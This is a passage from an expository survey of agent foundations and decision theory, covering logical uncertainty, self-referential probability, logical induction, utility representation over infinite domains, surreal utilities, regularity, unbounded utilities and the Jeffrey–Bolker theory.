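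It is also hard to say how far the impossible worlds should be allowed to depart from logic. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, points out that if they can break any logical rule, the resulting agents can't make even the simplest deductions. But if every world obeys each easy rule of inference, it also obeys difficult proofs, which are just long chains of easy steps. Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that an agent be certain of B once it has learned both A and that A implies B.

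Any such repair leaves the agent without a grain of truth, meaning that its prior contains no correct hypothesis, as Demski and Garrabrant observe. If a computable distribution gave one list of sentences a positive probability, a program could reproduce that list, but by Gödel's theorem no program can produce a list that is both complete and consistent.

### The probabilistic liar

An agent might be unsure about some statements that concern its own probabilities. Let G be the sentence "the agent's probability for G is below one half". Suppose the agent reasons coherently, understands G and always knows its exact probabilities.

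- If its probability for G is below one half, the agent is certain that it is. The agent is therefore certain of G, so the probability is 1.
- If its probability for G is one half or more, the agent is certain of that too. The agent is therefore certain that G is false, so the probability is 0.

Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent exists. Like Prior's theorem, this argument involves no counting.

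The diagonal construction lets a sentence refer to itself in this way. It numbers all the descriptions of numbers, such as "is even", and uses a table whose entry in row a, column x is the agent's probability that description a fits number x. One of the descriptions, numbered g, is "is the number of a description that, according to the agent, has a probability below one half of fitting its own number". G is the sentence that description g fits the number g. If the agent knows its own probabilities exactly, each entry in row g is 1 if the diagonal entry in the same column is below one half, and 0 otherwise. In column g these are the same entry, so its value would have to be a fixed point of this rule, but the rule jumps from 1 to 0 at one half and has no fixed point.

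With truth values in place of probabilities, the table leads to a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s. Weaver (2025) gives its general form in *Truth and meaningfulness*: no consistent and sufficiently expressive formal system contains a truth predicate for its own sentences. A truth predicate has to make every sentence equivalent to the claim that it is true, so "snow is white" must be equivalent to "'snow is white' is true". If a system had such a predicate, it would also have a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true". L would then be true if and only if it was not true, which is a contradiction.

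Logicians usually respond by moving talk of truth into a separate, stronger language, much as Kaplan moved claims about all propositions into a higher order. Others accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. Weaver applies Tarski's equivalence only to meaningful sentences and concludes that we can't assume even these have definite truth values. We then have to reason about truth with intuitionistic logic, which doesn't include the law of excluded middle.

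### Knowing oneself almost exactly

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried another response, which was to keep probabilities and slightly weaken self-knowledge. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They require that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

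if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Here P('φ') is the expression the agent uses for its own probability of φ. If that probability lies in an open interval, however narrow, the agent is certain that it does, but it needn't be certain of the exact value.

A probability below one half for the sentence G still leads to a contradiction, because the agent would be certain that it was below one half. A probability above one half does too. But if the probability is exactly one half, the agent is certain only that it is between 0.499 and 0.501, between 0.49999 and 0.50001, and so on. The agent can therefore assign a probability of one half to the claim that its probability for G is very slightly below one half. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the result, uses a threshold of 30%. The agent then thinks there is about a 30% chance that its probability is slightly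 below 0.3 and about a 70% chance that it is slightly above.

The difference has to be infinitesimal, meaning smaller than every positive fraction. This is consistent because no list of first-order axioms can rule out infinitesimals. However, G is false, since the probability isn't below one half, and the agent will never learn this by reflecting further.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches the proof that such probabilities exist, which uses Kakutani's theorem, as does the existence proof for reflective oracles. The proof matches each coherent assignment of probabilities P with all the coherent assignments that are certain of every true open-interval statement about P. We need an assignment that matches itself. The theorem requires that limits of matching pairs also match, which is why the intervals have to be open. If P(φ) lies strictly inside an interval,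 so do all sufficiently close values, so certainty about the interval carries over to the limit. Certainty about an exact value doesn't carry over, because a sequence of probabilities can approach one half without equaling it.

The proof doesn't provide a way to calculate the probabilities. The agent also can't be certain that it satisfies the principle. Let H be the sentence "the agent's probability for H is below 1". If the probability were below 1, the agent would be certain of that and therefore of H, so the probability would be 1, which is a contradiction. The probability is therefore 1, and the agent is certain of H, which is false. If the agent were also certain of the principle, it could follow this reasoning and conclude that its probability for H is 1. It would then be certain both that the probability is below 1 and that it isn't.

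These probabilities can also lead to bad decisions. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* considers a version of G with a threshold of 0.1, so the agent gives it a probability of 0.1. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, while option B pays $5. Option A should be worth $9. But the principle doesn't constrain what an agent believes conditional on an action it is certain it won't take. An agent that is certain it will choose B can therefore believe that G is probably true if it chooses A. It then values A at less than $5 and chooses B, as it expected.

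*How to express self-referential probability* instead adapts Kripke's theory of truth, leaving some statements about an agent's probabilities unsettled. For a problematic sentence, the theory may settle only that the probability is between 0 and 1 inclusive. This avoids infinitesimals but gives less information, rather like the agents in Scott's spaces whose responses never narrow down.

### A market for mathematical statements

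Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. They treat the probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false, and each day anyone can buy or sell shares at that day's prices. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction lists the theorems of some set of axioms.

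The traders are strategies that a program can compute efficiently, meaning that the time needed for day n's orders grows no faster than some fixed power of n. We value a trader's shares under every assignment of truth values that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader exploits the market.

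This weakens a traditional argument for the laws of probability, which holds that a rational agent should never accept bets that guarantee it a loss. By that standard, anyone who knows a digit of π that the agent doesn't can exploit the agent. Here, a trader may win on a thousand digits, but it can't keep winning forever.

The market's prices come to reflect patterns because traders could otherwise profit from them. Suppose an efficient program generates one theorem a day, and its theorems keep selling for less than 99 cents. A trader that buys them all makes at least a cent on each, so the prices must eventually rise towards $1, often long before the slow process proves the theorems. Similarly, if no efficient trader can predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" tends to 10 cents. If it stayed above 11 cents, traders could profit by selling.

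A version of the liar paradox shows why traders need one further restriction. For each day, take a sentence that is true if and only if its price that day is below 50 cents. A trader that bought the sentence below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would profit every time. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude this trader by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices. A permitted trader has to switch gradually from buying to selling, so at some price it does neither. They prove that the price of such sentences tends to 50 cents, as in Christiano and colleagues' theory but without infinitesimals.

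Continuity also makes it possible to find the prices. The program gives each trader a limited budget and combines them into one large trader, adding more over time. Brouwer's theorem guarantees prices at which the large trader has nothing to gain, and the program can find prices close enough that it gains at most 1/2^n dollars on day n. Its total gains therefore never exceed $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large one would make unlimited profits, so none can. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, states this result for any such process of deduction.

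### Expected values and self-trust

To rank options, an agent needs expected values as well as probabilities. Suppose a formula picks out a number X, and the axioms prove that there is exactly one such number and that it lies between 0 and 1. X might be the utility that results from running a long program. On day n, Garrabrant and colleagues define its expected value as the average of n prices:

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + … + P_n(X > (n − 1)/n)].

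On day 4, for example, the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" might be 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The expected value of X is then the average of these prices, 0.6. As n grows, the thresholds get closer together and the expected values converge. In the limit, the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values.

A logical inductor can also have beliefs about its own future prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a sentence's price today is approximately the inductor's current expectation of its price on a given later day. They also prove a form of self-trust. Roughly, conditional on the later price being above 0.9, the inductor already gives the sentence a probability of at least about 0.9. The errors shrink to zero over time. The theorem replaces "above 0.9" with a condition that takes effect gradually around the threshold, because a sharp cut-off would bring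 back the liar paradox. Formal proof systems can't have comparably strong self-trust, since by Löb's theorem a consistent system can't prove that whatever it proves is true.

### What the criterion leaves open

All these results describe long-run behaviour. If we replace a logical inductor's prices on the first million days with random numbers, it still satisfies the criterion. The results therefore guarantee nothing to an agent that has to choose today between $100 and Lipman's box. Prices on any given day may also be incoherent, with the prices of a sentence and its negation adding up to more or less than $1.

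Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their program is far too slow to use, that its errors may shrink slowly, and that it doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about. They also leave unclear how well it answers questions about what would follow from something impossible, which is the kind of question the agent choosing between the $5 and $10 bills needed answered.

Any computable method is also limited in how it can generalize from individual numbers to all numbers. It seems reasonable for an agent's probability that every number has property F to approach 1 as the agent confirms "n has property F" for more and more numbers. But Mercier and colleagues prove that coherent probabilities with a closely related property give every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0. By Tarski's theorem, such probabilities can't be defined in the language of arithmetic,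 so no algorithm can compute them. A logical inductor therefore has to give up this kind of generalization, and may never become sure of a true statement about all numbers.

Logical induction is still the most developed theory of its kind, and Demski has drawn on it in his work on preferences. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as one way to give probabilities to unproved statements and compares it with proof-based agents, which either find a proof within a fixed limit or learn nothing.

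### Preferences about programs

So far mathematics has mattered only because it affects something else, such as the money in a box. In the 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai proposes that an agent could have preferences about mathematics directly. The agent has a list of programs it cares about and a utility function over combinations of their execution histories, which are complete records of what each program does. Some of these programs run the agent's own code, so the agent's choice of output determines how they continue. Dai suggests treating the physical universe as one such program.

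In one of Dai's examples, a being called Omega tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent starts with $100 and weights the two versions of the program equally. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that pays ends up with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, for an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends up with $100 either way. So Dai's agent pays, even after seeing the coin land heads, because it still cares about the tails version.

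There are countably many programs, and the combinations of their histories form a set, so no cardinality argument prevents the agent from ranking them. But a program with fixed inputs has only one history, so only one of these combinations is possible and the rest are impossible worlds. So Dai's agent needs a way to judge how likely an impossible combination is, given each output it might choose. Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" for this and calls logical uncertainty an open problem. A logical inductor could supply some of the probabilities, but it doesn't yet give reliable answers about outputs the agent won't choose.

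### Weighing all mathematical structures

Dai then considers an agent that cares about all mathematical structures. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically, and Dai thinks a general decision theory should allow for this. Such an agent would try to improve the parts of mathematics that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about.

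Even an agent that cares only about programs would find it hard to give them all weights. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights have an infinite sum. One could give shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff's predictor does, but which programs are short depends on the programming language. The choice of language affects a predictor less as evidence comes in, but evidence won't correct the weights of Dai's agent, because they express how much it cares about each program.

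Mathematical structures are even harder to handle, because every set counts as a simple structure and all the sets together form a proper class. An agent can give positive weight to only countably many structures, just as it can give positive probability to only countably many worlds. If it adds up weighted values, it therefore ignores almost all structures.

Dai suggests ranking combinations of sentences in a formal set theory. There are only countably many sentences, so this is manageable, but Tarski's theorem limits how the agent can describe its preferences. Suppose it wants every sentence to be true, and gives the nth sentence a value of 1/2^n if it is true and 0 if it isn't. The total is a real number whose binary digits record which sentences are true. No formula of set theory can define that number, because such a formula would also define truth. The definition of expected value above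 therefore doesn't apply, but the agent can still multiply each value by the probability it assigns to the sentence and add up the results, to any desired precision. So it can have these preferences and estimate how well they are satisfied, even though it can't define its utility function in its own language.

### Betting on the continuum hypothesis

Some mathematical statements may have no definite truth value. The best-known candidate is the continuum hypothesis, Cantor's conjecture that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither refute nor prove it. Some philosophers and mathematicians think it is nevertheless true or false. Others think that the concept of a set doesn't determine whether it is true, or that there are many universes of sets and it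 holds only in some of them.

If the hypothesis is true or false but no one can know which, an agent can still coherently prefer a bet on it to a sure $40, just as it could prefer a bet on an event too far away for anyone to observe. A logical inductor that uses the standard axioms assigns the bet a price that converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, as it does for every sentence the axioms leave undecided. But the logical induction criterion refers only to what the axioms prove, so the price isn't evidence about whether the hypothesis is true.

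If there is no answer, the agent can still make some comparisons by considering both ways of settling the question. A bet that pays $100 if the hypothesis is true and $60 if it is false is better than $50, because it pays more either way. But this method doesn't rank a bet of $100 on the hypothesis against a bet of $100 on its negation. The agent's preferences are then incomplete in the harmless way that Jeffrey allowed, because assigning any probability to the hypothesis would rank the two bets coherently. If there are many universes of sets, choosing that probability could amount to deciding how much to care about each kind of universe, much like choosing weights for Dai's programs.

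This method assumes that one of the two cases must hold. If the agent used intuitionistic logic, which Weaver recommends for reasoning about truth, it couldn't assume that a bet paying $100 in either case would pay.

Preferences about execution histories largely avoid this problem. Anyone with enough time can check what a program does in its first million steps, so there is a fact about it on almost any philosophy of mathematics. Whether a program ever stops is less straightforward, because no finite amount of checking can show that it runs forever. Still, far fewer people doubt that this question has an answer than doubt that the continuum hypothesis is either true or false.

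## Whether any scale of value is large enough

An agent that ranks everything may still have no utility function, because a utility function must give each level of the ranking a different number. The real numbers always suffice for a finite domain, which has finitely many levels, but may not for an infinite one. The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that a complete and transitive preference relation has a real-valued utility function if and only if the domain has a countable subset Q such that, whenever the agent prefers b to a, some member of Q is at least as good as a and no better than b.

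That member can be a or b itself. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) explains that requiring a member strictly between a and b would exclude the whole numbers in their usual order, even though each number can serve as its own utility. Every countable domain meets Debreu's condition, since the whole domain can serve as Q.

Suppose an agent cares about health above all and uses wealth only to break ties, and a real number measures each. A real-valued utility function can represent these preferences only if there is a countable set of outcomes, Q, that contains, for any two outcomes, one of the two or an outcome ranked between them. At every level of health, the agent prefers wealth 1 to wealth 0. The member of Q for that pair must have the same level of health, so Q needs a different member for each of uncountably many levels. No countable set can have that many members, so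 this agent has no real-valued utility function. The obstacle is how the agent orders the outcomes, since there are only as many of them as real numbers.

### An uncountable climb

A ranking of outcomes can also be too long for the real numbers to represent. A countable ordinal has only countably many ordinals before it, and there are uncountably many countable ordinals. For example, there might be an outcome x(α) for each countable ordinal α, with the agent preferring later outcomes to earlier ones.

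1. If u is a real-valued utility function, u(x(α)) is less than u(x(α + 1)), so there is a rational number between them. Pick one for each α.
2. If α comes before β, then α + 1 is no later than β. The whole step from x(α) to x(α + 1) is therefore below the step from x(β) to x(β + 1), so the two steps have different rational numbers.
3. There are uncountably many steps but only countably many rational numbers, so u can't exist.

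Avoiding such climbs isn't enough to guarantee a utility function. The agent that puts health first has no uncountable climb, yet it has no real-valued utility function. *New characterizations of completely useful topologies in mathematical utility theory* (2024) discusses stranger cases called Aronszajn chains, uncountable orderings with no uncountable climb or descent. Real-valued utilities can represent only the countable parts of these orderings.

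Leaving gaps in the ranking doesn't help either if the agent still ranks the climb. An agent with gaps can use a weaker kind of utility function, which gives better items higher numbers but puts no condition on items the agent doesn't compare. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) shows that such a function can exist even when no countable subset meets Debreu's condition. But the proof above uses only comparisons within the climb, so it rules out these functions too.

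One could replace the real numbers with a larger scale, but a theorem that Friedrich Hartogs proved in 1915 limits this approach. For any set V, there is an ordinal whose predecessors can't be matched one-to-one with members of V. This is because each ordinal whose predecessors can be matched corresponds to a way of ordering part of V. These orderings form a set, so the ordinals that can be matched do too. The ordinals as a whole don't form a set, so some ordinal can't be matched.

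For any set V of values, there is an ordinal length so great that a climb of that length, in which each item is better than all those before it, needs more values than V contains. So if there are climbs of every ordinal length, no set of values is enough for all of them. This is a problem only if the scale is chosen in advance or the domain of items is a proper class. If the domain is a set, we can always make a large enough scale by treating each group of equally good items as one value.

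### Worlds with larger and larger populations

Whether outcomes keep getting better like this depends on what the agent cares about. The agent discussed earlier always prefers more happy people, through every infinite cardinal. If all these populations are possible, there are sequences of ever better outcomes of every ordinal length, because the infinite cardinals are ordered like the ordinals. Giving up continuity is then not enough, since the agent has no real-valued utility function even if it never considers a lottery.

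A natural reply is that value has an upper limit. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes Robert Aumann's argument for this. If utilities had no limit, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize would be so good that the gamble would be better than a long and happy life, even if losing meant something far worse. Aumann finds that unreasonable.

But an upper limit on utility doesn't solve this problem, because the proof also works for utilities between 0 and 1. To have a real-valued utility function, the agent must become indifferent to further increases at some countable stage. That may be reasonable for someone who cares only about their own life, but it is much harder to accept for someone who cares about everyone, because beyond some point extra happy people wouldn't matter at all.

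Another reply is that infinite worlds are mostly incomparable. Askell argues for this in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018) from four assumptions. The first is transitivity. The second is the Pareto principle, that one world is better than another if both contain the same people, some of them are better off in the first, and nobody is worse off. The third is that we can change who occupies which position in a pair of worlds, and the fourth is that doing so doesn't affect how the two compare.

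Suppose worlds A and B contain different people, and each has countably many happy people and countably many unhappy ones. The happy people might outnumber the unhappy by nine to one in every region of A, and the reverse might be true in B.

1. Suppose A is at least as good as B.
2. Put B's people in the positions of A, and call the result A*. Put A's people in the positions of B, and call the result B*. Then A* is at least as good as B*.
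3. Since there are infinitely many positions of each kind, we can arrange for everyone who is happy in A* to be happy in B too, along with some people who are unhappy in A*. So B is better than A*. In the same way, we can make B* better than A.
4. So A is at least as good as B, which is better than A*, which is at least as good as B*, which is better than A. By transitivity, A is better than itself, which is impossible.

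The same reasoning with A and B exchanged shows that B isn't at least as good as A either. Askell considers giving up each assumption and finds every option highly undesirable. The conclusion may also matter in practice, because current measurements are consistent with an infinite universe containing infinitely many people.

Askell's result is a serious problem for completeness, but an agent could accept it and still prefer each larger infinite population to the last. The argument only works if A's people fit the positions in B and vice versa, so it doesn't apply to two worlds with different infinite numbers of people.

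Even an agent that can rank infinite worlds may have no real-valued utility function for them. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra prove this in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Inter-generational Equity* for an endless series of generations, assuming the Pareto principle and a mild fairness condition that exchanging the fortunes of two generations makes no difference. The proof again uses the fact that the rational numbers are countable. Let r₁, r₂, and so on be the rational numbers between 0 and 1. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let S(p) be the future in which generation n is happy exactly when rₙ is less than p, and let T(p) be the same future with one more happy generation. By Pareto, T(p) is better than S(p). If q is greater than p, infinitely many generations are happy in S(q) but not in S(p), so S(q) is better than T(p), after exchanging two generations in T(p) if necessary.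 The intervals between the utilities of S(p) and T(p) would therefore never overlap, and each would contain a different rational number. This is impossible because there are uncountably many values of p.

### Surreal utilities

In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) take utilities from the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway constructed in stages. Each surreal number has the form {L | R}, where L and R are sets of earlier numbers and every member of L is less than every member of R. The new number is the simplest one that fits between them. At first there are no earlier numbers, so L and R are both empty, which gives 0. Next come {0 | } = 1 and { | 0} = −1, and later {0 | 1} = ½. After infinitely many stages we get {0, 1, 2, … | } = ω, which is greater than every whole number, and {0 | 1, ½, ¼, …} = 1/ω, which is positive but smaller than every positive fraction.

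The stages continue through all the ordinals, so the surreal numbers include every ordinal as well as every real number, and they form a proper class. There are enough of them to assign utilities to a sequence of ever-better outcomes of any ordinal length, because outcome number α can have utility α.

The ordinary rules of arithmetic also apply to them. Suppose three gambles on a fair coin each give an infinitely good outcome on heads, but on tails the first gives a utility of 0, the second 10,000 and the third −10,000. If we write the infinite utility as ∞, all three gambles have expected utility ∞, although the second is clearly better than the others. If we write it as ω, their expected utilities are ω/2, ω/2 + 5,000 and ω/2 − 5,000. Cantor's infinite numbers don't give this result, because adding 5,000 to an infinite cardinal leaves it unchanged, and sums of ordinals depend on the order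 in which we add them.

Chen and Rubio prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in which utilities and probabilities can both be surreal numbers. In one of their examples, Theresa gives probability 0.6 to the god Odin and 0.4 to the god Ra, each of whom offers his followers salvation with infinite utility ω. Worshipping Odin has an expected utility 0.2ω higher than worshipping Ra, so no finite sum of money could persuade her to switch. If salvation had a finite utility n, a bribe with utility greater than 0.2n would be enough.

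The theory has several limitations. If Theresa's probabilities differ only by 1/ω, Odin's advantage is worth 1, and a small bribe can outweigh it. Chen and Rubio admit that their theory can't represent someone who would refuse the bribe. This follows from their version of the continuity axiom, which allows gambles with infinitesimal chances. They also consider only finitely many states, because the theory of infinite sums of surreal numbers is still incomplete. *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020) adds that surreal probabilities are less expressive than real ones, mainly because there is no general principle for carrying facts about real numbers over to surreal ones.

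The philosopher Alan Hájek objects that if salvation is worth ω, it no longer looks like the best possible thing, because ω² is infinitely greater. Chen and Rubio reply that utilities only represent preferences, and the existence of a larger number doesn't mean that anything is worth that much. This is a good answer for salvation, but it doesn't help an agent that always prefers a larger infinite population, since for that agent there is always something better.

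### A chance for every possibility

The scale of probabilities can also be too small. Suppose an infinitely thin dart is about to hit a board. A ticket that pays $100 if the dart hits one particular point seems better than no ticket, but if that point has probability zero, the ticket's expected value is zero. An agent might avoid this by giving every possibility a probability above zero, a requirement known as regularity. But real-valued probabilities can meet this requirement for at most countably many mutually exclusive possibilities, for the same reason that a lottery can give only countably many worlds a chance above zero.

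Infinitesimal probabilities may not solve the problem. Hyperreal number systems, which add infinitely small and infinitely large numbers to the real numbers, can be as large as we like. But Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, argues that any fixed scale is too small for some collection of possibilities. Suppose there are more possibilities than the scale has values, and we put them in order. For each possibility x, there is the event that the truth comes before x in this order. If x comes before y, the event for y includes everything in the event for x, plus x itself. Since x has a positive probability, the event for y is more probable. So the agent needs a different probability for each possibility, and the scale doesn't have enough. Pruss's examples are propositions such as "there are exactly n entities", where n can be any cardinal up to some very large one.

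*Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory* (Mancosu and Massas 2023) shows that regularity already fails when there are just as many possibilities as values, if every set of possibilities has a probability. The proof uses a theorem from a 1904 paper by Ernst Zermelo. It labels each value with a different possibility. It then starts with the empty set, adds the possibility that labels that set's probability, and repeats this step with each new set, continuing through the ordinals. There are too many ordinals for every label to be new, so one eventually repeats. At the first repetition, a set has the same probability as a smaller set inside it, so the possibilities in the larger set but not the smaller together have probability zero.

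Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, accepts the mathematics but denies that we should choose the scale before we know the set of possibilities. We count finite collections with whole numbers, which are still right for that purpose even though we need other numbers for infinite collections. Similarly, for any set of possibilities there is a hyperreal scale on which they can all have positive probabilities. We can keep these within an infinitesimal of any real-valued probabilities we started with.

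This seems right for any set of possibilities. But if the possible worlds form a proper class, the probabilities in Pruss's argument would have to form one too. *Sets and Probability* (2019) considers the even stronger requirement that a set be infinitely less probable than a larger infinite collection, including a proper class.

Regularity causes problems even on a large enough scale. Timothy Williamson pointed out that if a fair coin lands heads forever from the first toss with probability p, it should also land heads forever from the second toss with probability p, since the two series are alike. But the first event also requires heads on the first toss, so p is half of p, and p must be zero. A regular agent has to give the two series different probabilities. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* proves that, under regularity, rotating or shifting a set of outcomes can also change its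 probability. For example, if a wheel is marked at 0, 1, 2, 3, … radians, turning it by one radian moves each mark to the next position, which gives the original set without its first point. The rotated set must then be less probable than the original, although it has the same shape.

### When no value is the right one

If an agent's utilities have no upper limit, some lotteries have no suitable value on any scale. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. In *Infinite Prospects*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs (2020) imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally. A version that pays nothing after n tosses is worth $n to her, because each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value. The full gamble is better than every such version, so it is worth more than any finite amount. But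 it always pays a finite amount, so it is worth less than anything that is better than every finite amount. No outcome, real or invented, could therefore be exactly as good as the gamble. Surreal utilities don't help, because the same reasoning applies to an outcome with any surreal value.

Paul Christiano's post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* derives a contradiction without assuming that the agent has a utility function, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive. Suppose the agent values each extra year of happy life equally, and a lottery gives no extra years with probability 1/2, one year with probability 1/4, three with 1/8, nine with 1/16, and so on. Now suppose each prize becomes a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up.

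| Probability | Original prize | Replacement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 years | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 year | 0 or 3 | 1.5 |
| 1/8 | 3 years | 0 or 9 | 4.5 |
| 1/16 | 9 years | 0 or 27 | 13.5 |

Every replacement is better than the prize it replaces, so the new lottery should be better than the original. But the new lottery gives nothing with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, one year with probability 1/4, three years with probability 1/8, and so on. This is the same as the original lottery, so the agent would have to prefer that lottery to itself.

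Unlimited losses make things worse, because whether a lottery looks good can then depend on how we group its prizes. Suppose a lottery gives +1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, +9 with probability 1/8, −27 with probability 1/16, and so on. If we pair the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair has a negative average, so the lottery looks bad. If we instead set the first prize aside and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first prize is positive and every pair has a positive average, so the lottery looks good.

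These contradictions depend on lotteries with infinitely many prizes. The utility function on all worlds described earlier used only finite lotteries, so it could be unbounded without contradiction.

### Keeping value limited

Russell and Isaacs argue that preferences like Lin's are irrational. Lin has a St Petersburg ticket, and a stranger offers her $100 to exchange it for a ticket to a separate but identical gamble. She spends $50 travelling to make the exchange. On arrival she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16, so she keeps her own, which is worth more to her than any finite amount. She would have kept it whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she is certain to end up with her original ticket and $50 less.

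One proposal for avoiding this is an infinite version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose a question has countably many possible answers. If one option is at least as good as another given each answer, and better given some answer with positive probability, it is better overall. The corresponding rule for lotteries, Countable Independence, does not require utilities to be real numbers. According to a theorem in Russell's *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (2020), complete and transitive preferences satisfy this rule exactly when they can be represented by giving each outcome a list of numbers between −1 and 1 as its utility, and comparing expected utilities at the first place where they differ. The lists can have any ordinal length. For example, if a trip to the aquarium has utility (1, 0), a trip to the park (0, 1) and staying home (0, 0), then any positive real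 probability of the aquarium, with staying home otherwise, is better than the park for certain.

Such a scale can represent a sequence of ever-better outcomes of any ordinal length. Let the list for outcome number α have a 1 in each of its first α places and 0 everywhere else. Later outcomes are then better, but each improvement is infinitely smaller than the one before. Countable Independence rules out the opposite pattern, in which each larger infinite population is infinitely better than the previous one, relative to an empty world. More generally, it rules out any infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the previous one, relative to some fixed baseline.

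That is a strong restriction, and Russell and Isaacs are not sure they believe it. They quote the philosopher Vann McGee's objection that if utility has a limit, then for some future date, one should trade a thousand years of utter happiness starting on that date for a Snickers bar today. Someone might also prefer any nonzero chance of extra life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar if the extra life were long enough. That preference seems perfectly reasonable, but the restriction rules it out if no finite life is infinitely better than a dollar.

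### Keeping value unlimited

Several commenters on Christiano's post would keep unlimited utilities and reject the lotteries instead, because extremely good outcomes may be correspondingly unlikely. Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) extends Savage's theory to unlimited utilities and covers any distribution with a finite average. Christiano replies that someone who thinks value could be unlimited should give some probability to facing a St Petersburg gamble, and every option would then have infinite expected utility. One commenter notes that Solomonoff's predictor gives some probability to such a gamble for any computable utility function without a limit, because its hypotheses include a program that picks a very high utility at random and searches until it finds an outcome at least that good.

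Another approach is to replace expected value with a weaker rule, stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. This rule ranks a St Petersburg ticket plus $1 above the ticket alone. In most simple choices neither option dominates, but *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) shows that the rule can give most of the same recommendations as expected value if the agent is uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the world contains. It doesn't require the agent to accept bets that depend on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

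An agent that ranks gambles only by their chances of reaching each level must value two gambles equally if they have the same chances. But Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* that coherent values for St Petersburg gambles with the same chances can't always be equal. Suppose ticket X is a St Petersburg gamble and the other two tickets also depend on a separate coin toss. Ticket Y pays $2 on heads and twice what X pays on tails, while ticket Z does the reverse. All three have the same chances of every payoff. But Y and Z together always pay $2 more than two copies of X, so an agent that values every dollar equally can't consistently give all three the same value.

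Christiano thinks that someone committed to utilities that have no upper or lower limit might do best to stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty. Such an agent would have preferences over uncertain states of affairs but not over lotteries, and would need a different theory to analyse them.

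## Preferences over events instead of complete worlds

Christiano's suggestion of preferences without lotteries resembles the theory in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions and never has to consider gambles that attach arbitrary chances to prizes. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, so philosophers call it the Jeffrey–Bolker theory. Its domain contains no complete worlds, so it is a natural place to look for a way around the paradoxes.

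### Desirability as an average

In Jeffrey's theory, the utility (or desirability) of a proposition depends on the different ways it could be true and on how likely each of them is. Let P(A) be the agent's probability for A and U(A) its utility. If A and B can't both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

*Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) uses the example of a refreshing swim with friends, which Savage had listed as an outcome. The swimmer might get cramp. If the agent gives a probability of 0.45 to swimming without cramp (utility 10) and 0.05 to swimming with cramp (utility −30), the utility of swimming is (0.45 × 10 − 0.05 × 30) / 0.5 = 6.

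The −30 is itself an average. It might combine a 2% chance of drowning, with utility −1,010, and a 98% chance of getting out safely, with utility −10. We can keep dividing possibilities like this forever, so nothing in the theory corresponds to Savage's outcomes, whose value doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs.

Jeffrey's theory also lets an agent use its actual probabilities for combinations of propositions. Savage's agent has to rank a gamble that brings fine weather if a coin lands heads, although no coin controls the weather. Jeffrey's agent ranks "the coin lands heads and the weather is fine" using the probability it gives to both happening. Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this the theory's main advantage. For the same reason, Jeffrey's agent doesn't have to rank Aumann's example of an act that brings sunshine if it rains.

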